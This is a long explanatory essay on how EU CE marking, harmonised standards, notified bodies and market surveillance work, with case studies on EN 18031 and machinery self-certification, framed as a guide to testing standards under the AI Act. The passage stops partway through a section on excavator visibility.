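# What the history of CE marking predicts about testing standards under the EU AI Act

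## What does a CE mark certify, and who checks it?

The European Union uses CE marking to regulate the safety of many manufactured goods, including toys, power tools and medical devices. Before selling such a product in the EU, a manufacturer has to show that the product meets the applicable safety laws and then put the letters CE on it. The legal method behind the mark dates from 1985. The EU's AI Act extended that method to high-risk AI systems in 2024, so the record of ordinary products is an imperfect guide to how AI testing might go.

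The CE mark on a product is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets the applicable EU laws. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix the mark, and by affixing it the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's conformity. No central EU body grants the mark, according to the European Union's *CE marking* guidance for businesses, though people often mistake it for an official stamp of approval. ECC Belgium, in *European product safety*, warns consumers that the logo neither indicates government approval nor guarantees safety.

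Staff of the European Commission (2008), the EU's executive, made a stronger claim, that a product that legitimately bears the mark is safe. That may be so, but it leaves open whether a given product bears the mark legitimately. For an ordinary drill, only the company selling it has judged this before the drill reaches the shop.

### Why Europe stopped writing detailed product laws

Until the mid-1980s, the European Community, the EU's predecessor, tried to remove trade barriers by agreeing on detailed technical laws, often for one kind of product at a time. Every government had a veto. The British minister Paul Channon told Parliament in March 1985 that this work had "proved disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985). The European Commission had proposed a different method that January, citing efficiency and speed.

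The Council of the European Communities adopted the method, under the name "New Approach", in its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985*. The method has four principles. First, legislators set only essential requirements, which are safety goals stated in general terms without saying how to reach them. Second, standards bodies, where industry experts do much of the drafting, write the technical specifications. Third, those specifications remain voluntary. Fourth, national authorities must presume that a product made to the agreed European standards meets the essential requirements. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standards must prove in some other way that its product meets the requirements.

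A law on machinery, for instance, can require a manufacturer to keep people's fingers away from moving parts and leave the width of the gap in millimetres to a standard. This appealed to legislators because one directive could settle the rules for a very large number of products "at a stroke" and then stand for years, while the standards changed with the technology. Trade was at least as strong a motive as safety. The Council wanted goods to move freely, and it treated national safety rules both as legitimate protection and as an obstacle that harmonisation should remove.

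In the 1985 text, the Council generally barred member states from inspecting products before sale, except in special sectors where a directive called for it, but let them spot-check goods already on the market. It also limited the New Approach to fields that lend themselves to standardisation and where legislators can separate essential requirements from manufacturing specifications. The Council had engineering products and building materials in mind. It thought the approach "would have little sense" where protecting the public would take a large number of detailed specifications in the law itself.

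### What the 2008 framework added

By the 2000s, the EU had been passing New Approach laws for about two decades. These laws defined the same terms differently, and the companies that certified products were not all equally rigorous. In 2008 the EU therefore adopted the New Legislative Framework, which consists mainly of two texts.

The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) is a template for later product laws. It contains common definitions, duties for manufacturers, importers and distributors, conditions for certification companies, steps for dealing with dangerous products, and a set of assessment procedures to choose from, which replaced an earlier set from 1993. The Parliament and Council could not legally bind future legislators to the template, so they committed politically to following it, while allowing exceptions in sectors such as medical devices.

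The second text, Regulation 765/2008, is directly binding. It sets the general principles of the CE mark and organises accreditation, in which a national body attests that a testing or certification organisation is competent for a particular task. The Regulation originally also covered market surveillance, in which public authorities check products already on sale. The EU moved market surveillance into a separate regulation in 2019 (Ashton, *European product act*, briefing for the European Parliament, 2026).

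### From the drawing board to the mark

A company that makes an electric drill first works out which EU laws apply, including those on machinery and electromagnetic interference, and identifies their essential requirements. It then analyses the risks, such as the bit catching a sleeve, the casing cracking or the motor overheating.

Next, the manufacturer chooses how to meet the requirements. It will probably use harmonised standards, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. These standards are voluntary even though the mark is compulsory, as Belgium's economy ministry, FPS Economy, points out. Most manufacturers still have good reason to use them. If a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard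 covers until someone shows otherwise.

The company then compiles a technical file containing a description of the drill, its drawings, the risk analysis, the design calculations, the test reports, a list of the standards applied, and an explanation of the solutions it used where it did not follow a standard. The drill then goes through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. If the drill passes, the company signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the mark. It keeps the file and the declaration for ten years and sends them to an authority only if asked.

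According to the European Union, the CE mark refers to the product's compliance when the manufacturer placed it on the market. If a customer later modifies the drill, the manufacturer may no longer be responsible for it. If the manufacturer changes the product itself, it has to review its declaration of conformity.

### The assessment modules

The checks that a product like the drill must pass can differ greatly. The 2008 Decision sets out procedures called modules, lettered A to H, and legislators choose among them for each product group according to the risk. Most of the modules are based on internal control, type examination or quality-system audit.

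Under internal control (module A), the manufacturer alone assesses whether its product conforms. It decides which tests the product needs, judges the results and signs the declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility. Nobody outside the company reviews any of this before the product is sold. Two variants add supervised product tests, either on each item (A1) or at random intervals (A2). The manufacturer may still use its own accredited laboratory for these tests, as long as that laboratory takes no part in designing or making the product.

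Type examination (module B) requires a notified body, a certification company or institute that a member state has authorised to assess conformity. The manufacturer submits its technical file, usually with a specimen representative of planned production. The notified body compares the specimen with the file, tests whether the manufacturer has applied the standards correctly, and tests any solution that departs from them. Legislators may also allow a version in which the notified body examines only the documents.

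A type-examination certificate covers only the design. Units made later, which the examiner has not seen, may contain a different plastic from a different supplier. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about changes that could affect conformity, but this relies on the manufacturer's honesty, and it has the most to lose from reporting them. Legislators therefore always combine module B (type examination) with a second module that covers production. The least strict of these, module C, leaves the manufacturer to control production itself.

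In a quality-system audit, the notified body examines how a firm designs, makes and checks its products. Module E covers final inspection and testing, module D adds the production process, and module H adds design. The auditors review the firm's procedures, inspection reports, calibration data and staff qualifications, and they visit the premises. At least one auditor must have experience with the product technology. After approval, the notified body audits the firm periodically.

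The auditors need not test the product. Under the template, the notified body "may pay unexpected visits" and may test products during those visits if it finds this necessary, but it does not have to do either. A manufacturer can therefore hold a valid approval even if no outsider has ever tested a unit, and much of what the auditors see is records the manufacturer wrote. This is a reasonable way to catch a careless firm, whose paperwork will tend to show the carelessness, but a much weaker way to catch a dishonest one. A stricter variant, H1, adds an examination of the product's design.

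Modules F and G come closer to what a layperson probably imagines. Under F the notified body tests every item or a random sample from each batch, and under G it examines a one-off product. But when a law requires an outside examiner, the manufacturer can often choose between product certification and quality assurance, in which the examiner looks mainly at the firm rather than the product. The manufacturer's need for this choice is one of the Decision's criteria for choosing modules.

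Electrical appliances and simple machinery make up a very large share of CE-marked goods, and their manufacturers do not have to use an outside tester, according to DGUV's *What does "CE-tested" mean?*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurers. The same is true of most toys, provided that harmonised standards cover all the relevant safety requirements and the manufacturer applies them. Otherwise, the toy needs a type examination. Breast implants are in the highest risk class of medical devices, so their manufacturers must use a notified body.

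| | Ordinary drill | Teddy bear | Breast implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests it? | The manufacturer, or a laboratory it hires | The manufacturer, or a laboratory it hires; a notified body if standards leave a gap or the manufacturer departs from them | The manufacturer; a notified body may test specimens or samples too, depending on the route |
| Who audits the firm? | No outsider | No outsider | A notified body that the manufacturer chooses |
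| What does an outsider examine before sale? | Nothing | Usually nothing | The design file and the quality system, or a specimen together with the controls on production |

A shopper cannot reliably identify these differences by looking at the product. When a notified body takes part in the production phase, its four-digit number appears next to the CE mark. If the body examined only the type and the manufacturer controlled production itself, the template does not require a number, and the product looks the same as one that no outsider has examined.

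### Who authorises notified bodies, and who pays them

Each member state has a notifying authority that assesses certification companies, reports the suitable ones to the Commission and the other states, and monitors them afterwards. Companies usually prove their competence with a certificate from the national accreditation body. Each country may have only one such body, which must be non-profit and may not sell the services it accredits. A state can also report an unaccredited company as suitable if the state supplies other proof of competence, but the Commission and the other states then have two months to object instead of two weeks. So before a high-risk product reaches the market, public authorities examine the company that certifies it, not the product itself.

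The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. To limit this conflict of interest, the 2008 Decision of the European Parliament and Council requires notified bodies to be independent of the products they assess and free from financial pressure. It forbids consultancy work that could conflict with that independence, and it forbids paying managers or assessors by the number or outcome of their assessments. To discourage manufacturers from shopping around, it also requires each applicant for a type examination or an audit to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body, and requires notified bodies to tell one another about refusals.

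These rules cover the salaries of individuals but do not change where the notified body's income comes from, and a manufacturer that found one notified body too demanding can take its next product to another. Outsiders also have little to judge the work by. After a type examination, the notified body may release its evaluation report only with the manufacturer's agreement, except to meet its obligations to the authorities.

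Oversight of notified bodies may tighten. The European Commission's 2026 reply to Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, lists mandatory accreditation of these bodies among the options for a revision of the framework, which the Commission expected to propose in the third quarter of that year.

### What authorities do after the sale

Public authorities do most of their checking after products go on sale. Market surveillance authorities can demand the technical file, evaluate suspect products, and order the manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall them. If the manufacturer does not act, the authorities can ban the product from their national market and alert the other member states. They can also act against a dangerous product even if it has the mark and a certificate and meets every legal requirement.

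Authorities have wide powers but check few products. They checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, according to Commission figures that Ashton cites. That is roughly 46,000 products for an EU population of about 450 million, in a year when 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the EU. The Commission calls the level of surveillance "insufficient".

It is harder to say how many unsafe products reach the market. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) reports that about 800 CE-regulated products a year were withdrawn from the European market as neither safe nor healthy. That figure includes only products that authorities caught, and with so few checks it could be a small part of the total.

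Fireworks provide more direct evidence on outside assessment, because EU law requires a notified body for them, and the evidence is discouraging. *CE marking of consumer fireworks is not functioning* (2021), a report by the Dutch inspectorate ILT, found that on average 75 percent of the consumer fireworks the inspectorate tested failed the requirements. The inspectorate took about a quarter of those off the market because of a high risk to consumers. Inspectors tend to test products they suspect, so the failure rate across all fireworks may well be lower. Still, all the fireworks that failed were supposed to have passed an outside assessment before they went on sale.

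## How does a standard become legal evidence of safety, and how can it lose that status?

A harmonised standard starts as a private document. Engineers write it, mostly on their employers' time, and standards bodies sell copies. The standard must go through the procedure in EU Regulation 1025/2012, which has applied since January 2013, before manufacturers can use it as legal evidence. Standards for the AI Act follow the same procedure.

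### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The European Commission begins by requesting a standard from one or more of three recognised bodies: CEN, the European Committee for Standardization; CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical products; and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. The request names the law and the requirements that the standard should support, and sets a deadline. A committee of member states votes on the request before the Commission issues it. The Commission isn't supposed to add demands that go beyond the law. Asked how far a request could do so, CEN-CENELEC replied in *Standardization Requests* (2021) that "it should not be the case".

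The standards body then has a month to accept or refuse the Commission's request. In 2020, CEN and CENELEC refused the Commission's first request for medical device standards. Since a 2022 amendment, only national standards bodies may make this decision, which excludes the large non-European companies that are members of ETSI.

If the body accepts, a technical committee hands the drafting to a working group of experts. Many of them work for manufacturers, test laboratories or consultancies, because someone has to fund their time over years of meetings. The EU helps fund organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, but in CEN and CENELEC only the national bodies can vote, and these organisations can only comment. The working group often starts from an existing text by ISO or IEC, the global standards bodies, and adapts it to European law.

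Once the draft is mature, the national bodies open it to public enquiry in their own countries, usually for about three months. Anyone may comment, but in practice only people who know about the draft can. The working group deals with the comments and revises the text. The national bodies then hold a formal vote, in which larger countries' votes count for more. If the text passes, the national bodies must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it.

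At this stage the standard still has no special legal effect. adamleonsmith's blog post *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* notes that the European bodies could in theory adopt standards that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". So the Commission checks whether the text satisfies the requirements it aims to cover. It employs outside experts, called HAS (harmonised standards) consultants, to read the drafts while the committee is still working on them. Commission officials make the final check.

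If a standard passes assessment, the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. This citation gives the standard its legal effect. It contains the standard's number and title, while the text stays with the standards bodies. The Commission had cited more than 3,600 standards by early 2022, according to its *Questions and Answers* (2022) on the standardisation strategy.

### What the presumption covers

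A manufacturer gets the presumption of conformity only from the edition of a standard that the Commission has cited, and only for the requirements that the standard covers. An annex to the standard, usually labelled ZA or ZZ, contains a table that matches its clauses with essential requirements of the law. If a requirement is missing from the table, the manufacturer has no presumption for it. For example, a drill manufacturer that follows a standard on mechanical hazards gets no presumption for requirements on electromagnetic interference.

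The presumption can also be rebutted. Suppose an inspector suspects that the drill's casing gets too hot. If the manufacturer followed a cited standard that covers overheating, it can respond with its test reports, and the inspector then has to show either that this drill doesn't follow the standard or that it fails the legal requirement anyway. Without a cited standard, the manufacturer has to explain in its technical file why its own solution meets the requirement, and the inspector can reject that explanation as unconvincing. The manufacturer may still use an uncited standard as supporting evidence but, as adamleonsmith notes, then carries a heavier burden of proof.

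Makers of toys and radio equipment may need an outside examiner, called a notified body, to assess their product if the cited standards do not fully cover the legal requirements. Besides changing the maker's paperwork, the Commission's decision to cite a standard can therefore determine whether the product is examined by anyone outside the company.

A manufacturer can follow a cited standard and still sell a dangerous product if the drafters missed a hazard or set a limit too loosely. The EU therefore needs ways to withdraw the presumption of conformity.

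### How the Commission can limit or withdraw it

The mildest way to limit a standard's legal effect is to cite it with a restriction. The Commission publishes the reference in the Official Journal with a notice that certain clauses give no presumption of conformity, or give it only under a condition. The text of the standard doesn't change, so a manufacturer who buys it without checking the Official Journal could easily miss the notice.

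A member state or the European Parliament can also make a formal objection to a standard. It has to explain in detail why the standard doesn't fully meet the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission consults national experts and then decides. If it hasn't yet cited the standard, it can cite it, cite it with a restriction, or refuse to cite it. If it has already cited the standard, it can leave the reference alone, restrict it, or withdraw it. Governments have used the procedure against standards for toys and machinery. A consumer group or a rival manufacturer can't start the procedure itself and has to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

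The objection doesn't suspend the presumption, so manufacturers can keep relying on the contested standard until the Commission decides, and a slow decision favours the seller. If a national authority acts against a dangerous product and the cause turns out to be a flaw in the standard, the Commission must also open the objection procedure against the standard.

Most standards lose their status when a new edition replaces them. The Commission usually sets a date for withdrawing the old edition's reference and lets manufacturers use either edition until then. After that date, a manufacturer can no longer use the old edition to get the presumption of conformity for units it puts on the market, but the withdrawal doesn't make products already sold illegal.

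### Two court rulings that changed the stakes

For decades, the legal status of harmonised standards was unclear. Private bodies write them and companies don't have to follow them, yet following them has legal consequences. The EU's Court of Justice addressed their status in October 2016, in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (case C-613/14).

The case began when James Elliott, an Irish builder, sued Irish Asphalt for breach of contract. He had laid the company's crushed stone under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret that standard. The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published "forms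 part of EU law". A private body had written the text, but the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work, and the standard's legal effects depended on the Commission's publication.

The Court also limited the presumption. That law used it to let construction products move freely across borders, and it did not bind the Irish courts when they judged whether the stone was fit for sale under the contract. A manufacturer whose product satisfies inspectors can therefore still lose a contract claim brought by its customer.

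In 2018, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled that refusal in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (case C-588/21 P). It reasoned that because harmonised standards are part of EU law, there is an overriding public interest in people being able to read them. The Court did not decide whether copyright protects such texts.

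These rulings gave the Commission more reason to be careful, because if a cited standard is part of EU law, the Commission is responsible for a text it did not write. Since late 2018 it has published citations as formal legal decisions, and it has become stricter about details that engineers may find trivial, such as undated references. Applying a harmonised standard often requires another standard that it refers to. If the reference has no date, the body that owns the other standard could revise it and so change what counts as compliance, without the Commission having read the revision.

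Industry thinks the Commission is too strict. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, complains in *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024) that a prescriptive approach puts undue pressure on experts and leads to frequent refusals. In its *Joint statement Common Specifications*, the Spanish standards body UNE attributes the continuous delay in citations to the HAS assessment and the final checks by Commission officials. Both organisations have an interest in lighter checks, and what the checks find in practice is better evidence than either organisation's complaints. It is hard to tell how much of the strictness comes from *James Elliott*, since Regulation 1025/2012 already required the Commission to cite only standards that satisfy the law.

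### EN 18031: a standard cited with holes in it

EN 18031 is a three-part cybersecurity standard for radio equipment, which here means internet-connected devices such as phones, routers, baby monitors and smartwatches. In October 2021 the Commission adopted rules requiring these devices to protect networks and personal data and, if they handle money, to protect their users from fraud. Manufacturers were to comply from 1 August 2024.

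The Commission requested the standards only in August 2022 and wanted them by the end of September 2023. When CEN and CENELEC couldn't meet that deadline, the Commission extended it to June 2024 and postponed the rules by a year, to 1 August 2025. They published the three-part standard in August 2024. The Commission cited all three parts in January 2025, with restrictions, which left manufacturers six months to work out what the restrictions meant for them.

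The Commission's widest-reaching restriction denies the presumption of conformity to any device that lets its user go without a password, which some clauses of EN 18031 allow. Under the part on personal data, toys and childcare equipment also get no presumption if parents or guardians cannot control access. The part on fraud lists several ways to secure software updates, such as digital signatures and access control, but the Commission considered none of them sufficient on its own for a device that handles money. It also excluded the rationale and guidance passages throughout the standard.

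The password restriction can be expensive for a router maker. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, a manufacturer may assess these cybersecurity requirements by internal control only if it applies cited standards in full. If its router lets the owner skip setting a password, the manufacturer needs a notified body, even if it has followed every clause of EN 18031. It can quickly avoid this by making the password compulsory, which is presumably what the Commission wanted.

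An optional password is a well-known weakness in home devices, and the standard still allowed it after drafting, public enquiry and a vote. This suggests that the Commission's review can catch weaknesses that remain after industry reaches consensus. But this is only one case, and such reviews also take time.

### How late do standards arrive?

EN 18031 took about two and a half years from request to citation, which is fast compared with the average of 6.1 years. CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) gives that average, based on the Commission's 2025 evaluation of the Regulation. The average presumably leaves out standards that never reach citation, so it may make the system look better than it is.

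CEN and CENELEC object that they're responsible for only part of this time. By their figures for 2024, drafting took 3.1 years for standards written from scratch in Europe and 4.4 years for those based on ISO or IEC work. Subtracting these from the average leaves roughly three years in the first case and under two in the second for everything else, mainly the Commission's work preparing the request and assessing the result. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different datasets, but it suggests that both sides contribute to the delay, and that a standard would still take three or four years even if the Commission did its part immediately. CEN and CENELEC add that development was even slower before the 2012 Regulation.

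EU product laws often give manufacturers two or three years to prepare. If the standards take the average time to produce, the law will usually apply before they are ready, unless the Commission requests them early or the legislators postpone the law. Medical devices are the clearest example. The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in April 2017. The Commission's first request for standards was refused in 2020, and it made a second in April 2021 for roughly two hundred standards, many of them revisions of existing ones. When the Regulation began to apply the following month, the Commission had not yet cited any standards under it. It cited the first five in July 2021 and had cited fourteen by January 2022.

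| | Cybersecurity of radio equipment | Medical Device Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| EU adopts the rules | October 2021 | April 2017 |
| Commission requests standards | August 2022 | May 2020 (refused); April 2021 |
| Rules apply | August 2025, postponed from August 2024 | May 2021, postponed from May 2020 |
| Commission first cites standards | January 2025 | July 2021 |

The medical device rules were delayed for a different reason, the COVID-19 pandemic. Device makers could still follow the uncited standards, and this did not make their devices less safe. But they had to justify their choices without the presumption of conformity, and notified bodies had no agreed legal benchmark for judging those choices.

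The pattern may be improving a little. The first European standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected products, came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That is about a year before most of the law's obligations start in December 2027. But the Act needs many other standards, and publication comes before citation.

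### Common specifications, the Commission's fallback

If a standards body refuses a request, misses its deadline or delivers an inadequate standard, the Commission can in some sectors write its own technical requirements, called common specifications. A manufacturer that follows them gets a presumption of conformity, as it would from following a cited standard.

How voluntary common specifications are depends on the law. Under the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers have to follow them unless they can justify a solution that is at least as safe. In June 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a less strict model, in a package that extends common specifications to a long list of product laws, including the one on radio equipment. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) describes them as an "exceptional fall-back solution" and leaves manufacturers free to show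 compliance in other ways.

The same text contains a clause that looks like a direct result of the fight over public access. Ordinarily the Commission must first ask the European standards bodies for a standard. It may skip this step, as a last resort and for a limited period, if a lack of cooperation by international standards bodies prevents the European ones from adopting international standards as harmonised standards. The Swedish National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) reports in its *Policy brief* that copyright restrictions have been keeping standards based on ISO and IEC texts from reaching the Commission. ISO and IEC earn money from selling standards, and a free European version threatens that income.

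Common specifications don't remove this difficulty. Kommerskollegium warns that it is unclear whether the Commission may freely publish specifications based on ISO or IEC texts, and that European rules may diverge from international ones if it avoids those texts. It is also unclear who would write the specifications. The joint statement that UNE published argues that the necessary expertise sits in CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and that nobody has properly investigated what it would cost to build it up elsewhere. This argument is self-interested but probably true, since the Commission would have to hire many of the same experts.

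### The proposal of October 2026

The Commission counts slow standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten", its name for the ten worst barriers in the EU's single market, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed replacing Regulation 1025/2012.

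*EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the new Regulation would set clearer deadlines for standards the Commission requests and define common specifications as a targeted fallback. Manufacturers could use interim deliverables to support conformity until the full standard is ready. The Commission could also draw on technical specifications from outside the European system, and let other standards organisations contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised. Standards developed under EU law would become free to read in dedicated repositories, in line with the Court's rulings. The Commission estimates that the average development time would fall from six years to four. *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (Bonini, 2026) reports expected savings of €300 million a year.

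Even if the estimate is right, four years is longer than many laws allow, so much of the practical benefit would have to come from the interim deliverables and the fallback.

The established standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are wary of the proposal. In a statement in Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE* (2026), they support the aim of faster standards but say that several elements of the proposal risk weakening the system it is meant to improve. Their main fear is fragmentation. They have an interest in objecting because they stand to lose their near-monopoly, but a manufacturer that has to follow texts from several organisations with different procedures might well agree with them. Reactions from the software world are warmer. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written for the open-source group OpenForum Europe, welcomes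 the proposal and expects open-source communities to benefit significantly.

Three associations of small firms, Small Business Standards (SBS), SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, gave the proposal a mixed response in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). They like the prospect of getting a presumption sooner from technical specifications, but they want common specifications and outside organisations to remain a strict last resort. They also worry that the cost of free access to standards will come out of the funds that pay for small firms' experts to sit on committees. In December the three used SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) to repeat their call for stronger representation.

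In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, written before the proposal appeared, the consumer organisation ANEC asked for focused amendments rather than an overhaul and insisted that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. It also wanted the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking harmonised standards, with a permanent multidisciplinary team replacing the HAS consultants. ANEC would like better checking rather than the reduced checking industry favours, though a permanent team might conceivably be quicker as well.

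ANEC's concern about speed applies most directly to the interim deliverables. Under the present CEN rules, a technical specification can be published without a public enquiry, the only stage at which people outside the committee are invited to comment. If such a document can support conformity, manufacturers get legal certainty earlier, but from a text that fewer people have examined. The Commission promises conditions and safeguards for its new routes, and Parliament and the Council can still add to them as they examine the proposal.

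## How well has self-certification worked for machinery?

Manufacturers certify most machinery sold in the EU themselves, without an outside examiner. They can do this even for some dangerous machines, such as circular saws, if they follow the right standards. Machinery is therefore a good test of whether a detailed standard can replace an outside examiner. The evidence is patchy, because authorities inspect few machines and accident statistics rarely identify the machine involved.

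### Three layers of standards

About 800 harmonised standards support the Machinery Directive, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). They come in three types. Type A standards contain principles for all machines, type B standards deal with a hazard or safety device that many machines share, and type C standards cover one kind of machine, such as chain saws.

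In a press that stamps metal brackets, a worker puts a steel sheet between two tools, the press closes, and the worker takes out the bracket. The obvious danger is that the press will crush the worker's hand.

The designer starts with EN ISO 12100, the type A standard on risk assessment. Following it, the designer defines how people will use the press and might misuse it, lists the hazards, and estimates each risk from the severity and probability of the possible harm. If a risk is too high, the designer should first try to remove it by changing the design, then add guards or other protective devices, and only then rely on warnings. The standard doesn't give a number for an acceptable risk, so the designer has to decide when the risk is low enough.

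Type B standards are more exact. EN 349, since replaced by EN ISO 13854, gives the minimum gaps that keep moving parts from crushing someone: 25 mm for a finger, 100 mm for a hand and 500 mm for the whole body. But a press has to close its tools completely to do its job, so the designer may instead put a light curtain in front of them, a row of beams that stops the press when a hand breaks one. Another type B standard, EN ISO 13855, gives the minimum distance between the curtain and the tools:

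S = 2,000 × T + C

S is the distance in millimetres, and 2,000 is the assumed speed of a hand in millimetres per second. T is the time in seconds between the hand breaking a beam and the press stopping. C allows for how far fingers can reach through the curtain before it detects them, and is zero if the beams are close together. If the press takes 0.15 seconds to stop, the curtain must be at least 300 mm away. An inspector can check this with a timing device and a tape measure.

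A type C standard for presses lists the hazards to consider and the safeguards that suit each way of working. This settles many questions that EN ISO 12100 leaves open, but the designer still has to judge, for instance, whether workers will be tempted to disable a light curtain that slows them down.

Using the layers of standards together takes some skill and money. Respondents to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Machinery Directive* (2018) worried that manufacturers may look at only one standard when several apply. One said that most standards cost €50 to €200 each and that a type C standard usually makes sense only with a set of type A and B standards. Nearly two-thirds of firms in the sector have fewer than ten workers.

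### The exemption for dangerous machines

Annex IV of the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) lists 23 categories of dangerous machinery and safety devices, including circular saws, chain saws, vehicle lifts and some hand-loaded metal presses. Under Article 12, manufacturers may assess these machines themselves if they build them to harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, an outside assessor, called a notified body, must either examine a specimen of the machine or approve the manufacturer's full quality-assurance system. This loosened an earlier version of the Directive, which had required outside assessment for some of these machines.

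This gave manufacturers a strong reason to follow the standards, since doing so saved them the notified body's fee and the wait for a certificate. It also made unusual designs more expensive. A press maker with a guard that the standard didn't allow for would have to pay for an examination, even if the guard was safer than those it did allow.

The people who write standards had a less healthy incentive. Many of them work for manufacturers, and a type C standard that covers every relevant requirement frees their whole industry from compulsory outside assessment. A committee therefore gains much more from covering every requirement somehow than from covering each one strictly. This is an inference from the rule, and the Commission's check before citation should limit the effect. Respondents to the evaluation did complain that a few large multinationals often dominate the drafting. Coverage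 has improved since 2018, when the European Commission reported gaps for some Annex IV machines. In April 2026, CEN-CENELEC told the expert group that type C standards covered all the Annex IV requirements.

The exemption seems to have been popular. Industry responses to the 2018 evaluation suggest that about 80 percent of conformity assessments were self-assessments of machines outside Annex IV. Another 10 percent were self-assessments of Annex IV machines, 8 percent were type examinations and 2 percent were approvals of a full quality-assurance system. On these figures, manufacturers used the exemption for about half of their Annex IV assessments. But the figures come from firms that chose to respond, so they are only a rough guide to the whole industry.

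### What inspectors found

Authorities in 13 member states ran a joint campaign on chain saws and vehicle lifts. Both are Annex IV products, so the campaign allows a direct comparison between products that had passed a type examination and products that only the manufacturer had assessed. According to the evaluation, the authorities found significantly more technical faults in the type-examined products, and all the products without a technical fault were self-assessed.

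This doesn't show that outside examination makes machines worse. The two groups of firms probably differed from the start, since firms with good engineers may be more likely to follow the standards in full and self-certify, while firms that depart from the standards have to use a notified body. Some faults may also have arisen in production, which a type examination doesn't cover. And the evaluation doesn't give the number of products or the size of the difference. Even so, the campaign, like the Dutch fireworks tests, found many faults in products that were supposed to have passed an outside examination, which is evidence against the view that a notified body's certificate guarantees a safer machine.

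People in the sector trust outside examination more than these results justify. In the Commission's consultation, 49 percent of respondents rated type examination as very effective at protecting users, while 41 percent gave that rating to self-assessment of Annex IV machines under a standard and 29 percent gave it to full quality assurance.

National inspection results are harder to interpret. Authorities in Austria judged 6 percent of the machinery they inspected to be non-compliant, and authorities in Denmark 79 percent. Machines move freely between the two countries, so the Danish inspectors were probably better at picking suspect machines or stricter about what counted as a failure. Neither figure is an estimate for all machines on sale, which would require inspectors to choose machines at random and test them all in the same way.

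National authorities also carry out few inspections. Nineteen countries carried out about 7,200 machinery inspections a year between 2010 and 2013, or 13 for every 100 machinery firms. Sweden carried out 1,904 of them, while Italy, one of Europe's largest machinery producers, carried out only 103. About three-quarters of the businesses the Commission consulted had not had a machinery inspection in the previous five years. A manufacturer that signs a careless declaration can reasonably expect not to be caught.

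The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the new law uses alerts from Safety Gate, the EU's warning system for dangerous products. Of the 138 machinery products in the system since 2017, the assessment counts 43 percent as belonging to Annex IV. But that figure includes 37 brush cutters and 4 log splitters, which Annex IV doesn't list. Without them, the count falls to 19, or about 14 percent. Even the corrected share depends on what authorities chose to inspect, and it doesn't separate self-certified machines from those that a notified body had examined.

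### What accident figures can show

Accident figures would be better evidence, since the safety rules exist to prevent injuries. In 2013, the EU had 1,863 fatal accidents in manufacturing, construction, and agriculture, forestry and fishing combined, and almost 1.2 million accidents that kept someone off work for more than three days. Accidents among plant and machine operators and assemblers fell by 46 percent between 2008 and 2013.

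The Commission concluded in its evaluation that it could not establish a clear link between the decline in accidents and the Directive, which began to apply at the end of 2009. Europe went through a deep recession in those years, and the 46 percent fall is in the number of accidents, not in accidents per hour worked. The statistics also don't record which machine was involved or whether a fault in it caused the accident.

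The data had not improved much by 2026. CSIL, which the Commission hired to study accidents with high-risk machinery, reported at a meeting in April that national data were inconsistent and lacked detail. The European Injury Database, which would have added accidents outside work, was incompatible with the other data. Member states at the meeting agreed that investigators should establish, for each accident, whether the machine itself was at fault.

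Accidents are easier to attribute to a weak requirement when the hazard is narrow. In 2019, France recorded eight serious or fatal accidents in which an agricultural machine touched a live overhead power line, including one that killed two people. French and other national authorities concluded that the Directive's requirements on this risk were insufficient. Such cases can reveal a weak requirement, but not whether self-certified machines cause more injuries than examined ones.

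### Excavators that met the standard but not the law

EN 474-1 is the general safety standard for earth-moving machinery such as excavators and loaders. An excavator's driver sits beside a large boom and in front of an engine housing, and both can hide a person standing nearby. Severe accidents caused partly by poor visibility are common on construction sites, according to KAN's *Earthmoving machinery*.

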